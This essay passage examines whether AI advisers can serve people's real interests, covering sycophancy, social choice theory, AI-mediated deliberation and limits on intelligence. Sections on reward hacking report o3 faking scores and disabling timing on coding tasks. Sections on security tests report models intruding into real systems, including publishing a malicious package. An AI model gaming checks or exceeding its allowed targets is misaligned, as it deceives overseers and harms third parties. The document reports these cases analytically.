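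Users in this study gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. Ratings fell below the usual level when users seemed to have acted on a script or a value judgment from Claude. But users who had taken on false beliefs and seemed to have acted on them still rated the conversations favorably. So a developer who asked for ratings a week later, instead of immediately, would catch many of the messages people regret but few of the false beliefs.

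Replacing user ratings with a better judge may not be enough either. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. On invented prompts, it sometimes preferred the reply with more potential to undermine the user's judgment.

Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause could be a change in the models, in the users, or in who gives ratings. Anthropic says sycophancy fell across generations of its models. It thinks reducing sycophancy further is necessary but won't solve the problem, because users often invite the model to decide for them.

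### Cheating on coding tasks

The clearest evidence that a system knew what people wanted and did something else comes from programming. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's model o3 handled automatically scored tasks. In one, it had to write a very fast program for a calculation. Its program instead found and returned the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated. The program also disabled part of the timing, so it seemed to take almost no time.

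METR then asked o3 whether this plan fitted the user's intention. It answered "no" ten times out of ten.

Asking a model afterwards might prompt it to find fault with something it had thought was fine. The model might also have treated the task as a game in which tricks were allowed. METR tested this on another task by adding instructions, such as telling o3 not to cheat. The instructions made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most of its attempts. It did so in 14 of 20 attempts when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences. People could earn money for high scores on METR's tasks, but METR knew of only one case of a person cheating in this way.

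METR contrasts o3 with an older AI system that exploited the scoring in a boat-racing game. That system had no general knowledge of what the game represented, so it couldn't have known it was cheating. On some tasks, though, o3 reliably said that its cheating was what the user intended, and it may really have misunderstood those tasks.

How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task. METR found cheating in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks, but in every run of one task from another set, where the model could see exactly how the scoring worked. A likely reason for the cheating is that developers train models on tasks with automatic scoring, where cheating is a good way to get a high score. The score is like approval in the drinker's example, and what the user wanted is like benefit.

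METR warned that penalising models whenever another model detects cheating could teach them to cheat in ways that are harder to detect. That would be a serious problem for an AI that advises on housing, because a plan that lowers the official count of homeless people without reducing homelessness is much harder to spot than a program that copies the answer.

### Intrusions during security tests

In 2026 Anthropic found that four of its models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models had been looking for a piece of secret information in a fictional company's network. Their instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the test setup had given them access.

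In July, Anthropic reported that the models had treated the real systems as part of the exercise. This would mean the intrusions happened mainly because the models didn't know the systems were real. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now found that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that they had been reckless, continuing with the task even when this could cause harm.

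The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package in a public software library and later got into a real company's database. It kept describing its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the system responses Mythos 5 had received, one at a time and without other context. The copies classified 79% of these responses as signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly identified the system as real at about 1% of its steps.

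Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which it said so from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in about 45% of them. It abandoned its original route only when a message stated outright that the system was live and on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of replays.

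A reminder to attack only the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next step, and in 40% when the model had taken three more turns since. Mythos 5 could follow the instruction, but its tendency to continue what it was already doing soon outweighed it.

The other models that Anthropic studied closely made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that it didn't have permission. An unreleased research model investigated whether the internet was real and reached the wrong conclusion. It stopped once it realised its mistake, although it carried on in most replays.

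These intrusions don't fit neatly under either "failed to know" or "knew and did otherwise". Opus 4.7's mistake was partly about what it was allowed to do. Mythos 5 had the ability to recognise what was going on, but the task seems to have biased how it used that ability. An AI housing adviser with the task of emptying the waiting list might fail in the same way, treating reports of families sleeping in cars as data errors although a fresh copy would recognise them as real.

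Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their task or tried to hide what they had done. It also tested newer models in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took these actions only after their output stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30% may overstate the danger.

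### Ordinary requests and newer models

These failures are exceptions. Anthropic describes most of the conversations it studied as straightforwardly helpful. METR found cheating in only 0.7% of o3's runs on its larger set of tasks, though it may have missed some. After the intrusions, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other incident as bad. These findings partly support Carlsmith's complaint that pessimists ignore the uneventful conversations.

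The uneventful conversations are good evidence that AI systems are useful, but weaker evidence about why they behave well. If someone asks for a soup recipe or help with a tax form, the reply they like best is usually also the one that helps them most. Suppose this is true of 99 requests in 100. A system that aims only for approval and a system that aims only to benefit people would then behave identically on those 99 requests, and people would get what they needed from either one. The two systems would behave differently only on the remaining request.

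In recent system cards, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most of its alignment measures, including resisting misuse and not taking risky actions on its own initiative. It was slightly worse at resisting harmful instructions from whoever sets the model up. Sonnet 5 also did worse on alignment than Anthropic's more capable models, which is some evidence against the idea that alignment must get worse as capability increases.

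Mythos 5 is evidence on the other side. In June, Anthropic (2026) rated the alignment risk from Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as "very low". In the system card for their successors, Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the intrusions. The newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the simulated incident, so the higher rating mostly reflects Anthropic's reduced confidence in its ability to predict such behaviour.

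### What behaviour can show about motive

Behaviour can show what a system reliably responds to, which is one useful sense of "motive". Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, asked five models, all now old, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. The models tended to rate explaining code high and counting to a billion low. When the researchers later offered pairs of tasks in separate sessions, the models tended to choose the one they had rated higher.

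The models' scores beforehand were less closely linked to how well they did the tasks. The correlation with the quality of their work, as judged by another AI model, was about 0.33, so the scores account for only about 11% of the variation in quality. The study was also about enthusiasm for tasks, not concern for people, so it leaves open whether a system that says it cares about the drinker would still flatter him.

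A more direct test would separate approval from benefit. Researchers could write pairs of requests in which a candid reply is equally helpful, but users like it in one case and hate it in the other. A system guided by benefit would be candid in both cases, while one guided by approval would be candid only where users like it. The requests would have to look ordinary so that the model didn't detect the test. Researchers would also need independent evidence of which reply helps, such as results from trials that follow people over time.

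A system that passed might still be only weakly aligned, in Khamassi and colleagues' sense. It might be following a rule, such as "always mention the health risks", that fails in situations it doesn't cover.

Testers can't try every such situation in advance. Before the intrusions, Anthropic had never tested its models on a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its limits. It has since added one, and expects that other gaps in its testing remain.

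## Whether conflicting needs can be turned into a common goal

Even if developers fixed all of these faults, and the city's housing adviser understood every resident perfectly and wanted what was best for each of them, it might still have no agreed goal. Residents need different things, and the city can't pay for all of them.

### A vote that nobody wins

Say the council can afford one new programme, for housing, health or policing. Three groups, each a third of the city, rank the options like this:

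| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renters | Housing | Health | Policing |
| Older residents | Health | Policing | Housing |
| Shopkeepers | Policing | Housing | Health |

Renters and shopkeepers prefer housing to health, so housing wins by two to one. Renters and older residents prefer health to policing, so health wins by the same margin. Yet policing beats housing, also by two to one. Whichever programme the council picks, two-thirds of the city would prefer one specific alternative.

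The council could hold the vote in rounds, but then the order of the rounds decides the result. If housing faces health first, housing wins that round but then loses to policing. If health faces policing first, housing wins the final round, and if policing faces housing first, health does. The option left out of the first round always wins. An adviser that knew everyone's rankings could therefore get any result it wanted by suggesting an order, without lying to anybody.

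### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. He considered every possible rule for turning individual people's rankings into one ranking for the whole society, and asked whether any of them could meet five conditions:

- The rule works whatever rankings people happen to have.
- Its results are consistent, so if society ranks housing above health and health above policing, it ranks housing above policing.
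- If everybody prefers one option to another, society does too.
- Society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

With three or more options, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting fails on consistency, as the council found. A points system (two points for a first choice, one for a second) is consistent but breaks the fourth condition. In the city, it gives every option the same number of points. If the older residents then move policing to the bottom of their list, below housing, housing beats health by four points to three, although nobody has changed their mind about housing versus health.

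Better knowledge of people doesn't help here, because the theorem already assumes the rule has everyone's true rankings. But the theorem only rules out a rule that is guaranteed to work for every possible set of rankings, and many real questions are easier. If the council were only deciding how much to spend on shelters, and everyone preferred amounts closer to their own favourite, majority votes couldn't go round in a circle. The common-goal premise also requires only a goal the system can pursue acceptably, and people often accept losing a vote they consider fair.

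### Comparing what people gain and lose

Arrow's conditions also leave out how much each person stands to gain or lose. A ranking can show that renters put housing first and shopkeepers put policing first, but not that the renters are about to be evicted while the shopkeepers are tired of replacing windows. Amartya Sen showed in work published from 1970 onwards that a rule can avoid Arrow's impossibility result if it is allowed to compare different people's gains and losses. This is the optimist's best reply, since a system that understood needs could supply those comparisons.

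Here are some invented gains that fit the same rankings as before:

| Group | Housing | Health | Policing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renters | 90 | 45 | 0 |
| Older residents | 0 | 40 | 10 |
| Shopkeepers | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 95 | 85 | 30 |

Adding up the gains breaks the cycle, and housing wins. But the shopkeepers may object to the scale and argue that everyone should have an equal say, so each group's favourite should count as 100 and its least favourite as 0. On that scale health wins with 150 points and the other two get 125 each, even though nobody's circumstances have changed.

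Sen answered that rough comparisons can settle a good deal. We don't need an exact scale of happiness to say that Rome lost more than Nero gained when the city burned. In the table, policing is better than housing by a total of 25 points for the older residents and shopkeepers, but worse by 90 points for the renters. Housing therefore beats policing even if the council counts the other groups' gains three times as heavily as the renters'. The comparison between housing and health is much closer, and counting the older residents' gains 30% more heavily than everyone else's is enough to reverse the result.

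The adviser could provide much of the evidence for a scale. It might predict how many nights each renter will spend outdoors and how long each older resident will wait for a hip operation. Somebody still has to choose the scale, because predictions alone don't determine how many nights outdoors are as bad as a year of hip pain.

People do make such choices together, though it can be slow. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how the United States changed its system for allocating donated kidneys. The old system was based on time on the waiting list and the extra years of life a patient could expect, and critics thought it might be unfair to the elderly. The change took 20 years and many rounds of public consultation, and produced a formula that weighed ten factors and was widely praised by doctors and patient groups.

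### What people would want after reflecting together

In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed *coherent extrapolated volition*, in which a machine would look for a common goal by predicting what people would want after idealised reflection. The prediction also assumes that people "had grown up farther together", and the machine would act where their predicted wishes agree.

Some conflicts would probably disappear this way. The shopkeepers may want more police because they believe people sleeping in doorways break the windows. If they learned that suburban teenagers were breaking the windows, they might move housing to the top of their list. That one change would end the cycle, and housing would beat both other options.

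Other conflicts might remain however much people reflect on them. Two residents can agree on every fact about the city and still disagree about whether to help the worst-off people first or do the most good in total. Moral philosophers have long studied that question without reaching agreement. Interests can also conflict without any misunderstanding. A shopkeeper can fully understand what eviction would do to a renter and still care more about her own shop.

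Yudkowsky allowed for conflicting wishes by having the machine act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. But holding back isn't neutral. If the machine does nothing because a city remains divided over housing, renters get evicted.

Some wishes also seem to deserve no weight. Bill Hibbard pointed out in 2012 that some groups want to subjugate or exterminate others, and he thought that someone building an AI from human values might need to remove such wishes by "semantic surgery". Yudkowsky hoped that people would lose them by reflecting. If they didn't, whoever removed them would be making a large moral choice for everyone else.

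### The Habermas Machine

Although nobody can compute what humanity would want after ideal reflection, researchers can test whether AI helps small groups of people agree. The best-known attempt is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who thought that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it on groups of about five people, using questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

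Each member of the group privately writes a short opinion. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule uses the predicted rankings to choose the drafts that members see. The members then rank these drafts and write criticisms of the winner, and the machine produces revised versions for another vote.

The machine uses rankings, so Arrow's theorem applies to it. Its voting rule, the Schulze method, can find a winner in many cycles but would produce a tie in the city's perfectly balanced cycle. An earlier version compared how strongly people felt. In the 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues call it questionable to weigh one person's strength of preference directly against another's, and note that this may reward people who exaggerate. Sen's solution therefore has a practical drawback, at least until a system can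 detect who is exaggerating.

The 2024 experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. The researchers recruited most of them online, but 200 formed a representative sample for a virtual citizens' assembly. In one experiment, a member of each group acted as a human mediator and could earn a bonus for writing the statement that the others liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators were amateurs, so this doesn't show that the machine would beat a professional.

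Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group that splits four to one scores 60 points and one that splits three to two scores 20. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. One person switching to the majority in a group of five raises the score by 40 points, so the average effect is roughly equal to one such switch in every five groups.

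That is a modest effect, but reading and rating one another's opinions without a mediator had no effect. Human mediators seemed to bring people together about as well as the machine in the rounds where their statements won. The benefit may therefore come from having a mediator, human or machine. If so, the machine's main advantage is that it takes seconds and could in principle handle far larger groups.

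In the citizens' assembly, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, but views on Brexit didn't change.

### Whose views get into the statement

A group can reach agreement by ignoring its minority. Tessler and colleagues checked for this by measuring how closely each statement matched the opinions on either side. Minorities made up 29% of a group on average, and their views received 29% of the weight in the machine's initial statements and 36% after the criticisms. Participants' own opinions nevertheless shifted towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

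Later work has mostly criticised or adapted the machine instead of repeating the experiment. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) object in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that the Schulze method lets a slim majority override everybody else, so minorities did well on average but had no guaranteed protection. For example, if a model drafts 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority, the insulting statement wins whenever a slight majority prefers it to the others.

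They propose a veto whose power grows with the size of the group. A group of 30% of the participants could block a statement if its members all preferred more than 70% of the possible statements to it. The minority could easily block the insult. But ruling out bad options doesn't necessarily identify a good one, and the rule wouldn't settle the council's choice. With three equally available programmes and three equal groups, no group or pair of groups has enough power to block any programme, so all three remain.

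Ordinary chatbots may give minority views less weight than the Habermas Machine did. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 opinions on ten public questions and had 18 language models summarise them. The summaries tended to under-represent minority positions. If a council used a chatbot to summarise its consultation responses, the summary could leave out the dog owners who won't enter a shelter without their dogs.

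People who don't take part have even less influence. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join an AI-run deliberation, especially if they already distrusted AI. Even a perfectly fair summary of the views of those who joined would leave out the views of those who didn't.

Some critics doubt that agreement is the right aim. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the machine gives agreement too much weight and limits people to writing and rating opinions in private. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites the critic Volpe, who points out that Habermas himself didn't think deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus. *Habermolt* (2026) instead proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, because people have limited time to read and write. This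 would save residents a lot of time, but each representative would have to predict what its resident would think after hearing the others.

### Agreeing on a statement and settling a conflict

All three groups in the city might endorse the statement "We should look after those in greatest need and keep our streets safe," but the council would still have money for only one programme.

The machine's designers don't claim otherwise. In the 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues use "common ground" to mean what people accept for the purposes of a discussion, which can include a clear account of where they disagree. They intend the statements as a basis for later negotiation or voting. They also warn that the machine relies on people reporting their opinions sincerely, and ask whether participants would still do so if the outcome had real political stakes.

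Between April and July 2024, more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders used a similar method where the stakes were real. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground Between Israeli and Palestinian Peacebuilders* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes how participants wrote statements and voted on each other's. Software picked out the statements that had support on every side, scoring each one partly by its support in the least favourable group so that a large group couldn't outvote a small one. A language model then condensed these statements into a short list for people to check and vote on.

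Every statement on the final list won at least 84% support from each of three groups: Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. Some statements were quite specific. A call for an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages got at least 92%, and a demand to end the occupation and the expansion of settlements got at least 84%. This level of agreement is impressive for people whose communities were at war, but they had all chosen to work for peace, and none of them could commit a government or an army to anything. The list also included a call for an international fund but didn't specify who would pay for it.

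Konya and colleagues warn that people find it easier to agree on bland or abstract statements than on concrete ones. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues tested a version of this claim in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026). They measured a policy's ambiguity by asking raters whether it permits particular cases. Suppose the policy is to offer everyone "a suitable bed", and the case is offering someone a bed in a shelter that bans dogs. If a share *p* of the raters think the policy permits this offer, the disagreement score is 4*p*(1 − *p*), which is 1 when they split evenly and 0.36 when nine in ten give the same answer. The policy's ambiguity is its average score over many cases.

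When they used AI-simulated raters to score statements from two large public discussions, the more ambiguous ones did not attract broader support. Vagueness seemed to weaken strong agreement without winning over opponents. The analysis is preliminary, and a clear statement can still require nothing difficult of anyone. Even so, it's a reason not to dismiss every agreement as the result of vague wording. The council could use the same test before it votes to find out whether residents agree about the dogs.

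An experiment with simulated disputes was less encouraging. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, had 164 people play a seller in a dispute with a buyer, played by an AI system, over a basketball jersey. The buyer wanted a refund, each side had posted a bad review of the other, and both could demand apologies. Some disputes had an AI mediator, some had an untrained human mediator, and some had none.

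The AI mediator calmed the sellers down, judging by another model's ratings of their messages. It also suggested trade-offs at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators. Yet 47% of its disputes ended with someone walking away, compared with 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human one. The differences between those three rates could easily be due to chance.

Trade-offs help only when people care about different things. If the buyer mostly wants the money and the seller mostly wants the bad review removed, each can give up what matters less to them. The AI mediator seemed to raise the two sides' combined score in disputes like these, though the evidence was borderline. If the neighbours of a planned shelter mainly fear noise at night, a good mediator might win them over with a night porter and a later bin collection. If they don't want homeless people living nearby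 at all, there is nothing to trade, and the council has to decide whose interests come first.

### A system that serves its owners

So far the adviser has worked for the whole city. In his debate with Luke Muehlhauser, Hibbard mainly feared an AI that accurately learned the values of its rich and powerful owners and dominated everyone else for the owners' benefit. He considered this political problem harder than the technical one, and wanted a public movement to demand AI that benefits everybody.

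An AI like this avoids the problem of finding a common goal by leaving most people out. Suppose the city's landlords buy the adviser. They all want higher rents, and the adviser can predict which tenants will pay an increase, which will move out and which will go to court. It understands the tenants extremely well, and the landlords would consider its motives excellent.

### Spreading AI widely

In the essay that Meta published in August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg proposes a remedy for this kind of concentrated power. He argues that a single superintelligence would have to put some people's values above others', so he would give everybody their own agent and let competing interests check one another. He writes that if one person had a superhuman hacking system, they could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, defenders would use it to make all systems safer.

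He is right that no single system can give everybody what they want, but that doesn't rule out a system that treats everybody acceptably. A judge can be fair to both sides even though only one wins, and the common-goal premise requires only this kind of fairness.

Giving everyone an agent would help the tenants, who could match the landlords' forecasts with their own. It would do much less for problems that people can only solve together. Suppose the city has ten districts, and each could host a small shelter. For each shelter, the host loses 3 points from noise and lost parking, and every district, including the host, gains 1 point because fewer people sleep on the streets. If all ten districts host one, each ends up 7 points ahead. But whatever the others do, a district is 2 points worse off if it hosts than if it refuses. If every resident's agent pursues that resident's interests, all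 ten districts will refuse.

Good agents could also help here by negotiating a deal in which each district hosts a shelter if the other nine do. But any district that broke the deal would get 9 points instead of 7, so the deal would have to be enforced, for example by a council that can enforce its decisions. Zuckerberg does want governments to keep enough power to enforce the law. His own plan also depends on joint action, because AI companies would need to give governments early versions of their models, and to "coordinate and adjust" if self-improving systems behave harmfully. He says little about how personal agents would help people make such decisions together.

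The plan also includes a way to compare people's needs. Besides offering a free version, Meta would auction extra computing power, which Zuckerberg says would direct it to "whatever people collectively find most valuable". But an auction measures value by what people will pay, so a landlord who wants to raise his rents can outbid a tenant who is trying to avoid eviction, even if the tenant has far more at stake.

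Meta has a commercial interest in this argument. The Next Web puts its 2026 capital budget at roughly $145 billion, mostly for data centres, and reports that sceptics see personal superintelligence as new branding for a business built on engagement and advertising. This interest is a reason to ask whether billions of users would have any real control, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. Meta would still train the models and set the legal and safety limits on what agents may do, and its board would approve the criteria for releasing them. Meta also promises to release some open-source models, which would reduce its control because people with enough computing power could run and modify those models without its permission.

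## Whether a shortage of understanding keeps social problems unsolved

Suppose the city's residents had agreed on a fair goal for the housing adviser and controlled it themselves. A sceptic could still point out that the people running the city have always had human-level understanding of its residents. Caseworkers, doctors and homeless people know a great deal about why somebody ends up in a tent. The cider drinker still drinks, although his sister understands him well. If these problems needed only human-level understanding, someone would have solved them by now, so a machine with the same understanding should make little difference.

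This is a good argument against the claim that understanding is enough by itself, but it works less well against the claim that understanding is in short supply. A caseworker with 60 clients and a 40-hour week has 40 minutes a week for each client. An AI system that cost a few pence an hour could spend the whole week on one. It could also draw on every benefit rule and every published housing study, and share what it learned with the copies working for the other 59.

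The economist Noah Smith made a similar point in Asia Times in 2026. Birth rates limit the number of human minds, but companies can run more AI systems by building more data centres. He thinks this could raise output a great deal even if no machine were much smarter than the smartest people. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, imagines millions of copies of a system, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. A human-level system would be less intelligent than that, but it could still run in as many copies and at the same speed.

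However, a client who gets forty hours of expert attention instead of forty minutes still needs somewhere to live. How much the extra attention helps depends on why the problem remains unsolved.

### Depression, smallpox and apartment blocks

A social problem can persist because nobody knows a good enough remedy, because a known remedy doesn't reach the people who need it, or because people with opposed interests block it.

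Depression is hard to treat because doctors don't know enough about it. In STAR*D, a large American trial in the early 2000s, only about a third of patients became nearly free of symptoms on the first antidepressant they tried. Doctors still choose treatments largely by trial and error, and for some patients they never find one that works.

Amodei, who used to work in neuroscience but says he isn't an expert in psychiatric disease, guesses that powerful AI could lead to cures or very effective treatments for most mental illness within five to ten years. It might do so by inventing drugs, measuring and altering the activity of neurons more precisely, working out how brain networks go wrong, and improving talking therapies. If he is right about the science, few people would have reason to oppose the result. The treatments would still have to reach patients, and many people with depression get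 no treatment today.

Edward Jenner tested his smallpox vaccine in 1796, and the last natural infection occurred in 1977. For most of those 181 years, the main obstacle was delivering the vaccine. But a delivery problem can be partly a lack of knowledge. The final campaign needed new ideas, such as freeze-dried vaccine that survived the heat and a strategy of vaccinating the people around each outbreak instead of whole populations.

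Amodei is most optimistic about this part of development. He expects AI to improve the planning of vaccination campaigns and to produce remedies that are easier to deliver, such as a single-dose malaria vaccine. He guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. But a good vaccine can fail to reach people for decades. A measles vaccine has existed since 1963, yet the World Health Organization estimates that measles killed more than 100,000 people in 2023, mostly young children who had not been fully vaccinated.

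Opposed interests have held up housing in California. In 2018 a state senator proposed letting developers build taller apartment blocks near railway stations and busy bus routes, even where local zoning prohibited them. The bill failed in its first committee, and a successor failed in the state senate in 2020. A narrower version became law in October 2025, after years of bargaining. The central idea had been available the whole time, but too few legislators had supported it.

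Better understanding might have helped with part of that dispute. Some tenants' groups opposed the first bill because they feared that new blocks would push poorer people out, and evidence can help settle whether that happens. Evidence would do much less to persuade a homeowner who correctly predicts that a new block will shade his garden.

One person can face all three obstacles. The drinker may need a better treatment for dependence than anyone has found, a benefit that nobody has helped him claim, and a flat that the neighbours won't let anyone build.

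### Amodei's five limits

Economists call the extra output from one more unit of something its marginal return. It depends on what else is available. Amodei's example is an air force that has run out of planes, which gains little from hiring more pilots. He thinks people should ask the same question about intelligence: how much does being smarter help with a given task, and how quickly? He names five things that can limit the answer:

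1. **The speed of the outside world.** Concrete takes time to set, and nobody can learn whether people are still housed after two years in less than two years.
2. **The need for data.** A city may have no record of who is sleeping on friends' sofas.
3. **Intrinsic complexity.** Some systems are so chaotic that even an extremely intelligent forecaster could see only slightly further ahead than a good one.
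4. **Constraints from humans.** Laws, habits and elections all limit what a system can do without harming people or breaking rules.
5. **Physical laws.** No amount of intelligence can send a signal faster than light.

Amodei expects these limits to matter most at first. Over time, he writes, intelligence "increasingly routes around the other factors", though physical laws are absolute. A one-dose vaccine, for example, removes the need to find and treat the same person repeatedly. Mobile phones also avoided such limits by spreading through sub-Saharan Africa by ordinary commerce, without charities having to organise it.

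His forecasts are more cautious where human constraints matter more. In biology and medicine, he expects 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. He is less confident about economic growth and inequality, because economies involve many human constraints, including corruption and weak institutions. His "dream scenario" is growth of 20% a year in developing countries. He puts income per person at about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. Ten years of such growth would raise the African figure to about $12,400 if the population stayed the same, or about $9,700 if it grew by 2.5% a year.

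Amodei is more cautious still about peace. He sees "no strong reason" to expect AI to favour democracy and peace by itself, since it can help both sides of a conflict. Suppose, for illustration, that each side's chance of winning a planning dispute is its share of the total effort. If a shelter's supporters put in 2 units and its opponents 3, the supporters have a 40% chance. If AI makes both sides ten times as effective, the totals are 20 and 30, and the supporters' chance is still 40% despite the large increase in intelligence. Amodei hopes that democracies will lead in AI and use it to counter propaganda, but he says people would have to fight for that outcome.

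Critics think Amodei has misjudged the limits, but in opposite directions. *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (Marginal Revolution, 2024) treats human imperfections and institutional and legal constraints as more binding than Amodei does, and so predicts slower progress. One commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, on the forum LessWrong, doubts that anyone can be confident that most of these bottlenecks are unavoidable. AI could put far more intellectual labour into a problem than civilisation has ever put into anything. That seems a fair reason not to call a technical obstacle permanent, but a weaker reason to expect a way round opposition from voters who understand a plan and dislike it.

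### A ceiling on what intelligence can add

In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), the AI researcher Konrad Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu put the idea of a missing input into a mathematical model. They divide the economy into a physical sector and an intelligence sector. The physical sector includes everything that has to happen in a particular place, such as building, nursing and classroom teaching. The intelligence sector includes whatever someone could do from a computer. Physical inputs change the world, and intelligence helps people use them well. A school, for example, could get better teaching materials from AI, but it would still need teachers and classrooms.

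Let P be the output of the physical sector, I the output of the intelligence sector, and Y the total that they produce together. The general formula is:

Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here τ is the weight on the physical side, and ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. With equal weights (τ = 0.5) and ρ = −1, the formula simplifies to:

Y = 2PI / (P + I)

In this version the inputs are complements, meaning that each is of limited use without the other. If ρ is 0.5 instead, they are substitutes, and the formula becomes:

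Y = (0.5√P + 0.5√I)²

Here is what happens to total output when the physical input stays at 1 and intelligence grows:

| Intelligence (I) | Output if the inputs are complements | Output if the inputs are substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30.25 |
| Without limit | Approaches 2 | Grows without limit |

If intelligence and other inputs are complements, the first tenfold increase in intelligence adds 0.82 to output, the next adds only 0.16, and no further increase can raise output above 2. Output has no such limit if the inputs are substitutes.

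These figures are illustrative. In their own simulations, Kording and Marinescu set ρ to about −0.67, which also makes the inputs complements and, with equal weights, would put the ceiling at about 2.8. But nobody has measured how well intelligence can replace physical inputs, so they borrowed an estimate of how easily American manufacturers can swap labour and capital.

Applying the model to social problems is an analogy, because there is no unit for measuring the intelligence in a city's housing policy as there is for its flats. Still, the two formulas capture a real difference. While some flats are empty, better information about who needs them can substitute for building more. Once those flats are full, information and buildings become complements, and even a perfect matching system can't house more people without more flats.

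The analogy fits less well when people's interests are opposed. Planning permission isn't an input the city can add in small amounts, and a project's opponents can use intelligence to stop it.

An optimist can accept the first formula and still reject the ceiling, because P need not stay at 1. If AI helps people design cheaper buildings or useful robots, and P doubles, the ceiling rises from 2 to 4. With P still at 1, the ceiling would be 10 if the physical side had a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5. Kording and Marinescu expect physical inputs to grow more slowly than AI. They note that the price of AI for a given task has been halving roughly every six months, while industrial robots took 30 years to fall from over $100,000 to about $20,000.

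They also cite evidence that extra intelligence has had modest effects so far. Information technology never added more than about one percentage point a year to economic growth, although computing power was doubling every two years. In a 2024 American survey, people who used generative AI said it saved them 5.4% of their working time, or 1.4% averaged over all workers. Both results fit the model. But the survey asked about chatbots that are now obsolete, and the savings could also be small because employers had not yet learned to use the technology.

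### Hayek and the flat that is about to fall empty

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) argues against running an economy from one central plan. If a planner already knew everyone's preferences and all the available resources, finding the best plan would be a matter of logic, but no planner knows all this. Much of that knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place" and exists only in pieces scattered among different people.

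One of Hayek's examples is an estate agent, whose knowledge is almost entirely about temporary opportunities. An agent may know that a tenant is leaving on Friday, that the landlord hates advertising, and that he would accept someone on benefits if a person he trusted vouched for them. The local council's statistics might list the flat as one of 120 with a single bedroom. Producing that count requires leaving out the details that decide who could live there.

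Hayek thought that people on the spot should make such decisions. Prices would give them the outside information they need, so no one would have to gather all the facts. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without knowing why it is scarce.

His argument partly supports the bottleneck premise, since it treats the use of knowledge as the main economic problem. But it counts against the idea that a single adviser could solve the problem from the town hall. In Khaleej Times' *Would AI-enabled communism work*, the economist Daron Acemoglu reads Hayek as implying that even an all-powerful language model couldn't deal with knowledge of this kind. Amodei is also somewhat sceptical that AI could plan a whole economy, and doesn't think governments should give it that task.

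*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) describes two ways AI could weaken Hayek's argument. AI could record know-how that people previously couldn't write down or pass on, and it could process far more information than a human head office. Smith gives the example of Zeiss, a German firm whose mirrors are so smooth that if one were enlarged to the size of Germany, no bump on it would be higher than a millimetre. No one at Zeiss can fully explain how the firm makes them, because the skill consists of many small tricks spread across its employees. A rival could put cameras and sensors throughout its own factory, and let an AI system suggest small improvements and learn from the results.

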